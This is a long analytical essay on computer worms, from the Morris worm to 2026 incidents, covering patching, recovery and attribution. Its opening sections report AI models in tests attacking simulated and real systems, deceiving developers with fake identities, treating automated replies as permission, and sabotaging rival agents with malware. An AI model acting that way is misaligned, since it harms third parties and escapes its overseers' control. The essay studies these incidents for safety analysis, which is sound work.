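An interest in the score is a short-term motive because it concerns only the current test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* similarly concludes that the models in both companies' incidents seemed to be focused on their assigned tests rather than on independent goals. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that rogue groups of agents may tend to have ambitious goals. METR's finding suggests that a large group can also do serious damage while pursuing a narrow goal.

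Anthropic tested its models in a simulation of the attack, giving them a task they could not complete honestly. None of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. After researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on exercises that rewarded cheating, it attacked it in 38 percent of runs. Training a model to pursue a high score on each task may therefore be enough to produce such an attack, even if the model has no long-term goal. But this was one simplified scenario, and the training could have changed the model in other ways.

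### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

AISI followed up its July incident with a test in which nothing could reach the real Internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how language models simulated everything the agent encountered. AISI asked the agent only to complete a cyber-security test. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks so it could see what the model would attempt.

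OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they install) in 29.2 percent of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and that the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

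Vague instructions explain only part of this. After AISI rewrote them to say that only certain local systems were part of the exercise, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated Internet targets. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

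Astra's only assigned goal was to complete the test, so the simplest explanation for the attacks is that it was trying to achieve it. The percentages alone cannot establish this, because they only measure the model's behavior.

### Programmers who sabotaged each other

All the agents described so far were in hacking exercises, so they had been told to attack something. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with ordinary programming work. Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

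Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked each other out of accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic says they used "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". In its published examples, the agents fight over one machine, and no code spreads to another. The malware may have been self-replicating only in the sense that it kept restoring itself, so the experiment does not show that the agents made a worm.

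The wish to finish a routine job was enough to start the sabotage, but it doesn't explain the way many of the conflicts ended. Mythos 5's agents reached a truce in 98 percent of their runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out and then let them back in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the three languages and the losers gave up their assignments, which an agent that cared only about its assignment would have had no reason to do.

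### What the simulation explains

The behavior of agents that had been told they were in a simulation may reveal little about their intent, just as shooting people in a video game reveals almost nothing about whether the player would hurt anyone in real life. AISI names this as the main limitation of its Astra results, since the model may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial.

Anthropic's later tests give the objection some support. When researchers recreated the PyPI incident in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In all of those runs, the model had correctly written that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake.

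But the objection does not fit Opus 4.7, which described its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. Its mistake was about whether it had permission. When researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it touched the system fell from about 69 to 23 percent. The objection is also weaker for Mythos 5, whose behaviour hardly changed when researchers gave it much stronger evidence that it was on the real Internet. In the programming experiment, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered locking out its rivals while noting that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

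AISI could not establish to what extent the agents in its July test believed the scenario was fictional. None of these cases is good evidence that a model wanted to hurt anyone. A blunt enough statement that the Internet was real made Mythos 5 abandon its upload.

As with the Morris worm, the harm did not require intent. Anyone who wanted a model to release something harmful could also falsely tell it that it was in a simulation.

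## How far vulnerable machines limit the damage

Whatever the reason for a release, the size of the worm's vulnerable population puts a ceiling on the outbreak. Different things set that ceiling in each case:

| Case | What limited the targets | Where the outbreak stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Two makes of computer running Berkeley Unix | 1,000 to 6,000 machines |
| SQL Slammer | Unpatched copies of one database program, open to the Internet | Nearly all of them, at least 75,000 |
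| Witty | One company's security products | Nearly all of them, about 12,000 |
| WannaCry | Unpatched Windows machines that accepted outside connections | Hundreds of thousands encrypted before the kill switch took effect |
| NotPetya | Users of a Ukrainian tax program and the networks connected to them | No reliable total; almost every Windows machine at Maersk |
| ChainDrop | Packages whose publishers' credentials the worm could steal | 444 packages, as npm removed them |

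### Patches, firewalls, passwords and suppliers

A worm that scans the Internet can infect at most the number of vulnerable machines it can reach. In 2019 a researcher scanned the Internet for BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows remote-desktop service. NetSec.News reports that 7 million machines were listening for remote-desktop connections and about 950,000 of them were vulnerable. The scan missed machines behind a firewall, but a worm on the open Internet could not have reached them directly either.

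Slammer and Witty both infected nearly every machine they could, although Slammer's patch had been available for much longer. An older patch usually leaves fewer machines exposed, but it does not make those machines any safer.

Shared passwords can let a worm infect far more machines than just the unpatched ones, as they did with NotPetya. Inside a company, it could spread to any machine that accepted the same login, patched or not. When a worm arrives through a shared supplier, as NotPetya and the npm worms did, the customers who update most promptly are among the most exposed.

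WannaCry probably encrypted far fewer machines than it could have. Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm infected several times as many machines after the kill switch took effect as it had encrypted before.

### Patching half the machines

Suppose that administrators had patched half of Slammer's 75,000 machines before the release. The others would still have sent 4,000 scans a second each, but only half as many scans would have found a victim. The equation used for Slammer gives these results, starting from one infected machine:

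| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3 min 12 s |
| 37,500 | 20 seconds | 6 min 4 s |
| 7,500 | 1 min 39 s | 27 minutes |
| 750 | 17 minutes | 3 hours 30 min |

Patching half the machines would have halved the number of infections but given defenders less than three extra minutes. With the earlier correction for congestion, the worm would have taken about seven minutes instead of five. *Slammer Worm Dissection* estimates that a worm this fast could infect 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, while the uncorrected equation gives 11 minutes.

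The equation assumes that infected machines stay infected. Suppose instead that someone cleans and patches each one after an hour on average. Early in the outbreak, the number of others it infects in that time is

*R* = 4,000 × 3,600 × vulnerable machines ÷ 2^32

As with Witty, the outbreak dies out if *R* is below 1, which requires fewer than about 300 vulnerable machines. Administrators would have had to patch 99.6 percent of the original 75,000 beforehand to reach that number. With 750 left, *R* would be 2.5 and the worm would still infect about 89 percent of them. Cleaning each machine after ten minutes would raise the threshold only to about 1,800.

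Patching beforehand therefore reduces the total damage from a worm like Slammer but gives defenders almost no extra time. It helps much more against a slow worm. At six scans a second, Code Red would have needed about 16 hours instead of 8 to infect 90 percent of its targets if half of its 360,000 vulnerable machines had been patched. If administrators had also cleaned each infected machine within an hour on average, the outbreak would have died out, because a worm scanning at that speed needs about 200,000 vulnerable machines to keep spreading when infections last an hour. The laboratory worms that planned with a language model were slower still, so patching might delay them by days.

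These results depend on the worm choosing addresses at random. An attacker with a list of vulnerable machines wastes no time on patched ones, so patching reduces the number of victims without slowing the attack.

### Wormable flaws without a worm

Security specialists call a flaw "wormable" if a worm could spread through it without anyone at the target machine doing anything. Several wormable flaws in common software were not soon followed by a worldwide outbreak, which suggests that something besides a shortage of vulnerable machines limits worms.

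Microsoft published a patch for the BlueKeep flaw in May 2019. Decipher's *no public bluekeep exploit yet but clock is ticking* reports that CISA thought an exploit could spread as WannaCry had. Microsoft's *a reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) acknowledged that malware might never use the flaw, but added, "that's not the way to bet". When a researcher repeated his scan of 950,000 vulnerable machines after 48 hours, only about a thousand had received the patch.

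The first mass attack, in November, was not a worm. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, assumed that a server was working through a list of vulnerable addresses, according to *BlueKeep attacks are happening, but it's not a worm* (2019). The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Jake Williams, who runs a security firm, suggested that if it was a worm, it failed to reach critical mass either because enough machines had the patch or because the exploit was too unreliable.

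A shortage of vulnerable machines does not convincingly explain BlueKeep's limited damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ignore BlueKeep's Damp Squib, People Must Patch Faster* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont still counted over 724,000 exposed systems. If a worm were as slow as Code Red, each infected machine would have found 3.6 of them per hour. If infections lasted an hour on average, the worm would have kept spreading as long as more than about 27 percent of its attacks succeeded. With longer infections, a lower success rate would have been enough.

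Unreliable exploits are a better explanation for the lack of a worm, at least for attackers who depended on public code. According to Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit*, users of the exploit published in September had to enter details of each target by hand, and a mistake crashed the machine. But Dark Reading's *BlueKeep Exploits Appear as Security Firms Continue to Worry About Cyberattack* reports that security companies said they had built working exploits much earlier, within a week of the patch. These companies had no wish to release a worm, so the lack of one also depended on who had the skill to build a working exploit.

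Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record events. Attackers exploited it widely, but no worldwide worm followed. Thousands of products contained Log4j, and they handled incoming text in different ways, so an attack on one product might not work on another. The number of machines containing Log4j was therefore far larger than the number a single worm could have infected.

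### Millions of servers and 25 break-ins

The same problem arose in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that an attacker could take over a server with a single request, without logging in. The details leaked on 20 October, and PHP's developers published patches the next day.

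Almost a week later, Censys, a company that scans the Internet, counted 32.5 million PHP services that still showed a vulnerable version number. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of PHP services with a known version had the fix. Another 60 million did not show their version. Some suppliers repair PHP without changing its version number, so the 32.5 million includes some servers that were safe. Shodan, another scanning service, found only about 884,000 machines running PHP 8.1 or older, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. The two scans counted different things, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

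Attackers, including operators of a network of devices hijacked with the older malware family Mirai, made millions of attempts in the first few days. But Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in by 23 October. One obstacle was a common defence that puts a program's code and data at a different place in memory each time it runs. An attacker also had to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

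TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes what the security company Dream considered the first confirmed break-ins. The attackers had concentrated on one type of firewall. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* gives the numbers:

| Stage | Machines |
|---|---|
| Firewalls scanned | About 19,000 |
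| Possibly vulnerable | 240 |
| Broken into | 24, plus one internal server |

The attackers took control of only about one firewall in 800. Other PHP servers could be easier or harder to enter, but the case shows that far more machines can run flawed software than an attacker can take over.

No known worm has used PHP2Shell. The attackers installed tools that would let them return, which fits a third explanation for the absence of worms, that many criminals and spies prefer access that goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that intruders engaged in espionage and North Korean workers hired under false identities went undetected for a median of 122 days. Criminal groups also pass access to one another. A worm would attract attention, infect many machines its author had no use for, and prompt others to patch.

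That preference does not restrain an attacker who wants destruction, as NotPetya's attackers did. Still, the worms that never appeared show that a worm requires not only a flaw but also an exploit that works reliably on many machines and someone willing to let it spread.

### How long attackers and defenders take

Ezra and Zhang argue in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (2026), published by the venture capital firm a16z, that attackers used to be held back mainly by the work of building exploits, and that AI now does much of that work. If they are right, defenders have less time to install a patch before attacks begin. Several organisations measure parts of this race:

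| Measured by | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mean time from patch to first known attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication of a flaw to its listing as exploited | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| Verizon | Median time to patch fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Verizon | Share of flaws on the exploited list that organisations fully patched | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) |

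Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the Google figures. The negative value means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. This average covers only exploited flaws, and a few extreme cases can shift it a long way. One flaw that attackers used secretly for 400 days before its patch would cancel out 50 flaws that they first used eight days after a patch was released.

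*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, measures the time until CISA lists a flaw as known to be exploited. That listing may come some time after the first attack. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) gives Microsoft's median of under 24 hours from the discovery of a flaw to a usable exploit. That figure is not comparable with the others, because it measures the time until an exploit is built rather than the time until someone is attacked with it.

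SecurityWeek (2026) reports the patching figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The security company Qualys contributed over a billion records to the study, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). The typical organisation had about 50 percent more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, so the delay does not necessarily mean staff worked more slowly.

AI does not explain most of these changes. Google's mean had already fallen to −1 day by 2024, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". CPO Magazine (2026) notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, and the evidence for a larger effect comes from 2026.

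### What models add for attackers

In May 2026 a security team used Claude Code to study a patch for Drupal, a program for running websites. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* reports that the team had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch appeared. A person had to help once when the model got stuck. The article estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

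Attackers did something similar with PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Four days after a security notice in August, one operator set AI agents to work on exploits, and less than four hours later they broke into a real victim's system. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, the security company GreyNoise eventually identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries, though the attacker gained control of the wider network at only 12 of them. Ezra and Zhang add that the agents used a cheap open-weight model and got a list of targets from a scanning service. When the main campaign started the next morning, the attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

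The infected machines did not attack others, so this attack was not a worm. It still crossed borders as easily as one, and the agents even attacked countries that the operator had told them to avoid. A random scanner would lose time on patched machines, but the attacker avoided most of that delay by using a list of targets.

*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November, Google found another set of agents on an attacker's server. These agents compared software before and after a patch to find what had changed, then prepared exploits, though Google did not show that all of them worked. The server also held stolen data.

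Attackers may not even need a patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw when given only a rough idea of what it involved. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, and this becomes harder if a rumour is enough for others to find the flaw. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the patch, and could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

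The wider statistics fit these cases but do not prove that AI is responsible. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the period from January 2025 to August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly averages:

| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
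|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Others, by subtraction | 2.5 | 7 |

Already-published flaws account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional cases per month. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches, but they do not claim to have shown it. Attackers had used only about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

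A model can also increase the number of machines a worm can infect by giving it more ways in, as Guan and colleagues demonstrated in their laboratory. Suppose a worm can use any of 20 weaknesses, each present on 5 percent of machines independently of the others. It can enter 1 − 0.95^20 of the machines, or 64 percent. If administrators remove one weakness everywhere, the share falls only to 62 percent, whereas a worm that relied only on that weakness would have no targets left. Halving the prevalence of all 20 weaknesses would lower the share to 40 percent. In practice, weaknesses tend to occur together on neglected machines, so the share would be smaller.

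Combining flaws can reduce the number of suitable targets when an attack needs every flaw to be present. The attackers who used PHP2Shell against firewalls needed a second flaw to gain full control, so only firewalls with both flaws were suitable targets.

### What models add for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities before attackers do. Some of the problems behind PHP2Shell had been known since 2024, but people had judged them too complex to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers at the security firm Calif built exploits in early August 2026, partly with AI tools, and that OpenAI and the security firm Wiz later found the flaws independently. This gave PHP's developers time to prepare patches. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking known forms of the attack about nine hours before the flaws became public.

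Companies that run software on their own servers can gain even more from using AI to find flaws. They often repair these flaws without disclosing them, as ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) explains. Because the repair is made on the company's servers, customers don't have to install a patch and attackers can't study one. Public statistics leave out most of these repairs, so they understate how much AI helps defenders.

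Software that customers install themselves is harder to protect. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, and attackers were using it within four days of its publication. Publishing the flaw exposed every customer who did not patch quickly, but finding it was still useful, since someone else might have found it and kept it secret.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has sped up finding and exploiting flaws more than installing patches. That favours attackers for as long as old software stays in use. AI could favour defenders later if models find most serious flaws before new software is released. But many existing machines will never be patched. Tom's Hardware reported that 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions without active support when the flaws became public. PHP's developers made an exception and wrote fixes for some of those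 versions, but not for PHP 7.3 or earlier.

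## What was restored and what was lost for good

Old worms keep running for years on unpatched machines, but most of the services they disrupted came back within weeks. So whether a release "cannot be undone" depends on whether this means the release itself, the infection or the loss.

Nobody recalled any of these worms. Robert Morris had no way to recall his, and an outsider activated WannaCry's kill switch. The operators of the later npm worms could send new code to infected machines, so they might have been able to stop an outbreak, but there are no reports that they tried. PyPI removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. Only the researchers who built laboratory worms could reliably stop them, because they owned all the machines.

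The table covers infections and losses.

| What was affected | Case | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Morris worm | Most machines back online within six days |
| Services | SQL Slammer | Most within a day |
| Services | WannaCry, English hospitals | Two still diverting patients after four days |
| Services | NotPetya, Maersk | Two weeks to three months |
| Data | Witty | Never, without a backup |
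| Data | WannaCry | Never without a backup, apart from a few machines that free tools could rescue |
| Data | NotPetya, Maersk's directory | Nine days, from one surviving copy |
| Secrets | npm worms | Seconds to cancel a token; never for private messages |
| Money | NotPetya, Merck's insurance claim | Six and a half years to settle in full |
| Health | WannaCry | Hospitals could rebook appointments but not undo the delay |
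| Worm's presence | Morris worm | About a month |
| Worm's presence | SQL Slammer | Still scanning after 13 years |
| Worm's presence | Conficker | Nearly a million machines after six years |
| Worm's presence | WannaCry | Altered copies still spreading after two years |

Services could take longer to recover fully than the table suggests. Adiscon's *SQL Slammer Lessons*, written within days of the outbreak, mentions reports that South Korea was cut off for around six hours, but says some company networks would probably run poorly for several more days.

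The speed of a worm had little to do with how much it destroyed. Slammer spread fastest but deleted nothing, while the smaller Witty outbreak destroyed data. Losses depended first on the payload and then on whether the owner had a copy that the worm could not reach. Speed did matter for backups connected to the network, because a slow worm gives staff time to unplug them. Maersk's staff did not have that time, and the company's directory survived only because a power cut had taken one server offline.

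### Conficker after six years

Conficker is the best-documented example of an infection that nobody managed to eradicate. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Later versions also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. The worm switched off Windows updates and common antivirus programs, which made it hard to remove. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the number of Internet addresses with infected machines peaked above 6 million in 2010.

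Each infected machine tried 250 new web addresses a day in search of instructions. From early 2009 an industry group registered or blocked these addresses before the worm's creators could use them. Two small mistakes that March let the creators update some of the machines, which they used to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people. They largely abandoned the worm after that, so any later fall in infections was due to people cleaning or replacing their machines.

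*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured that fall in 62 countries, using data from February 2009 to September 2014. The data came from sinkholes, which are servers placed at the addresses the worm contacts so that they record every infected machine that connects.

Many Internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so one infected machine can look like several. The researchers reduced this problem by counting the addresses seen in each hour. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but it still shows how fast infections are declining if the share it misses stays about the same.

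Infections in each country rose to a peak, typically around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. If *H* is the number at the peak, the number *t* weeks later is

infected machines = *H* · e^(−*γt*)

The median country had a *γ* of 0.009, which means a fall of 37 percent a year, or a halving every 77 weeks. The fall was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and over 50 percent in the fastest. If a million machines remained in September 2014, a steady fall of 37 percent a year would leave about 4,000 in late 2026, and one of 23 percent would leave about 43,000. The true figure could lie outside this range, since nobody knows whether the rates held.

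Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to help people clean infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found that countries with these centres did no better than others at cleaning up Conficker. Few countries had one, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because its creators no longer controlled it. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

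In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems the worm mostly infected. Its victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace an old computer. Their machines were also open to newer malware. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in records of Conficker infections, although the overlap was only 6 percent in a day-by-day comparison.

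### Later sightings of Slammer and WannaCry

Restarting a machine removes Slammer, so the worm can persist only if some infected machines stay on or are reinfected. In 2003 and 2004 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, saw 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day scanning for it. Thirteen years after the release, the center saw about 50 a day, some of which belonged to researchers.

Even 50 infected machines could keep the worm going. If each sent 4,000 scans a second, as in 2003, then in about six hours they would together send as many scans as there are Internet addresses. A newly connected vulnerable machine would wait about six hours on average before the worm reached it, or longer if networks on the way blocked the traffic. With only two infected machines, the average wait would be six days.

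Chindipha and Irwin (2017), in *An analysis on the re-emergence of SQL Slammer worm*, found that two South African network telescopes received more Slammer traffic between 2014 and 2016, though the researchers had expected a steady decline. The security company Check Point reported a surge in late 2016 against targets in 172 countries and wondered whether the worm was making a comeback. But one infected machine can send thousands of scans a second, so a surge in traffic doesn't necessarily mean many new infections.

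WannaCry persisted in altered form. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie examined 2,725 versions from late 2018. All of them bypassed the kill switch, but their payloads were damaged and could not encrypt files. The most common version had been uploaded to a malware-scanning site two days after the original outbreak. Sophos blocked millions of attacks on its customers' machines, but that count does not show how many machines were infected.

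These broken copies gave their victims some accidental protection. WannaCry skips machines that already have it, so a machine with a harmless version would not catch a destructive one. The original was also still circulating. One of the people who had registered the kill switch's address said the switch had prevented about 60 million activations of the ransomware in June 2019 alone.

The switch could not protect networks cut off from the Internet. In August 2018 someone connected an infected device to the isolated network of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. The worm affected more than 10,000 computers there, according to *Ransomware* (2022).

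Attackers still look for machines that lack the patches from that time. TXOne Networks' *TXOne Honeypot Report* (2026) counted 131,772 attempts to exploit one flaw on decoy machines in the first half of 2026. Microsoft patched that flaw in the same bulletin as the one WannaCry used. Other malware uses these flaws too, so the attempts may be unrelated to WannaCry.

### Removing malware by court order

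Governments can sometimes clean infected machines when their owners have not. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the PlugX malware to steal information. One version copied itself onto USB drives and had spread to more than 90,000 Internet addresses by the time SecurityWeek reported on it.

The French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled this version in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, as Courthouse News reports. The malware had a self-delete command. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not harm other files or collect their contents, then obtained nine warrants to use it on computers in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says the operation had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks by the time the last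 warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

Other countries had to decide for themselves whether to remove the malware remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in remote removal and ten went ahead. Their campaign sent the removal command to 5,539 addresses. Together with the American machines, that is roughly a tenth of the 90,000, though the figures mix computers with addresses.

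An infected USB drive that was unplugged during the operation could start the infection again. The operation also could not recover information that the hackers had already stolen. It was possible only because PlugX contained a delete command and investigators controlled the server that could send it. Slammer had no such command, and ChainDrop's operators avoided relying on a single server that police could seize.

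### A worst-case worm

All these recoveries followed worms that fell short of the worst combination of speed, reach and destruction:

| Worm | Reached most targets within an hour | Used a flaw on millions of machines | Destroyed or locked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | Yes | No | No |
| Witty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conficker | No | Yes | No |
| WannaCry | No | Yes | Yes |
| NotPetya | Only inside company networks | Yes | Yes |

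The three properties cannot always be combined. Slammer and Witty spread quickly because a single message could exploit the flaws they used, whereas WannaCry attacked Windows file sharing, which needs an exchange of messages. But a worm can destroy data without slowing down much, as Witty did, and NotPetya spread through Maersk in minutes without Slammer's method.

In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated how much a worm attack could cost the United States. They assumed a well-funded attacker, such as a government, with a zero-day in a service that ran on most Windows machines. The worm would erase disks and damage the hardware of some computers. They counted only direct costs, such as repairs, lost working time and lost data, and concluded that $50 billion or more was plausible. *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004) gives their range as $52 billion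 to $103 billion.

Maersk's loss from NotPetya provides a rough check on the $52 billion figure. The company put its loss at up to $300 million and reinstalled 49,000 computers and servers, which comes to about $6,100 per machine. At that rate, an attack on 8.5 million machines would reach $52 billion. The typical cost per machine would probably be much lower, since few companies would lose the use of 17 ports, as Maersk did. At $1,000 per machine, the attack would have to destroy 52 million machines.

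Donelan objected that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, so companies might have budgeted for much of this cost. That is a fair point about the work of reinstalling one machine, but it does not account for data that had no backup, or for a company that has to rebuild all its machines at once while it cannot take orders.

Several of the conditions assumed in 2004 have since changed. Later that year Microsoft began switching on the Windows firewall by default, and most home computers now sit behind a router that blocks unsolicited connections. Automatic updates are more common, and many people keep their files on a provider's servers, so they lose less data when they lose a laptop. These changes would make the same attack harder to carry out or cheaper to recover from.

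Other changes have raised the potential damage. Hospitals, ports and shops now depend more on their computers, and NotPetya bypassed firewalls by arriving in a trusted update. The NSA's stolen exploit also showed that it was realistic to assume a government would know of a secret flaw in Windows. Still, NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in worldwide damage was only about a fifth of the lower figure, even before allowing for inflation.

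### Resilience or luck

This record can be read as reassuring because services came back every time, even at Maersk, which had to rebuild almost its whole network. Staff improvised with paper and WhatsApp, competitors took over some of the business, and most of the Internet's main links survived Slammer. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, but there was no detectable rise in emergency department deaths.

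The opposing view is that the payloads could easily have been worse. Weaver thought that a slightly larger Slammer could have erased disks, and Conficker's operators could briefly have sent a wiper to part of their network instead of fake antivirus software. Luck does not explain all of the mild payloads, because criminals and spies usually need the machines to keep working. But Maersk was lucky that a copy of its directory survived. If each of the 150 copies had a 1 percent chance of being offline during the attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 78 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, it would be 14 percent.

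The evidence for resilience is strong for services but much weaker for data, because few worms tried to destroy data on a large scale. All of this evidence also comes from outbreaks in which most organisations were unharmed and could help the rest. Maersk brought in 10,000 extra people to rebuild its 49,000 machines. Rebuilding 8.5 million machines at the same pace would take about 1.7 million people, and many of the companies that might have sent them would be rebuilding their own machines.

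## Whether attribution and punishment can deter a release

Some losses from a worm are permanent, so deterring a release would be better than repairing the damage afterwards. But of the people behind the five worms from 1988 to 2017, only Robert Morris stood trial.

| Worm | From release to public attribution | Outcome for those responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Three days | Conviction, probation and a fine |
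| SQL Slammer | No attribution in 23 years | None |
| Witty | No attribution in 22 years | None |
| WannaCry | Seven months | Charges against three North Koreans, no known arrest |
| NotPetya | Nearly eight months | Charges against six Russian officers, no known arrest |

For the last two worms, the table gives the time until the US government's formal accusations in December 2017 and February 2018. Ukraine's security service had already blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, and Britain's security minister had blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* dates the CIA's finding on NotPetya to January 2018.

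Criminal charges took longer. In September 2018, almost 16 months after WannaCry, US prosecutors announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. An expanded indictment in February 2021 added two more North Koreans, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. In October 2020, almost 40 months after NotPetya, prosecutors announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers.

### The case against Morris

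The Second Circuit's ruling on Morris's appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), states that he released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin at Cornell, a point the first investigators had left open. The *New York Times* still named him on 5 November 1988, because a friend who telephoned the paper accidentally revealed his initials.

A jury convicted Robert Tappan Morris in January 1990. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and made him pay the costs of his supervision.

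Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. The law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby prevents their authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. The judges had to decide whether "intentionally" covered the harm as well as the access. The 1984 version of the law had stated the required state of mind separately for the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress stated it only once, next to the access. The judges concluded that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to access the computers.

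They also rejected his argument that he had only exceeded the access he was allowed. He had used the mail program and the program that answered queries about users to get into machines, which was unrelated to either program's purpose, and his worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

The ruling matters for deterrence because, by the court's account, Morris did not foresee the damage. A penalty for crashing computers would not have worried him, but he knew he was entering them and might have worried about a penalty for that.

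Acquaintances also informed on the teenager who wrote Sasser, a Windows worm released in 2004. They approached Microsoft hoping for a reward, and German police arrested him about a week after the release. A court later gave him a suspended sentence.

Slammer's author left far fewer clues. According to *Slammer Worm Dissection*, the code contained no signature or comments, and no variable names that might have revealed the author's native language. Much of it came from a published exploit, and the rest took decent but unremarkable skill. Nobody found the first infected computer either. Researchers did find the first one for Witty, but this gave them only an Internet address.

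### Degrees of attribution

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a matter of degree, although people often treat it as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical evidence can show how an attack worked. Working out what kind of attacker was behind it takes more interpretation, and deciding who was responsible, and why, takes still more. Certainty therefore tends to fall as the questions become more political. How much effort investigators make depends largely on the damage and the political stakes.

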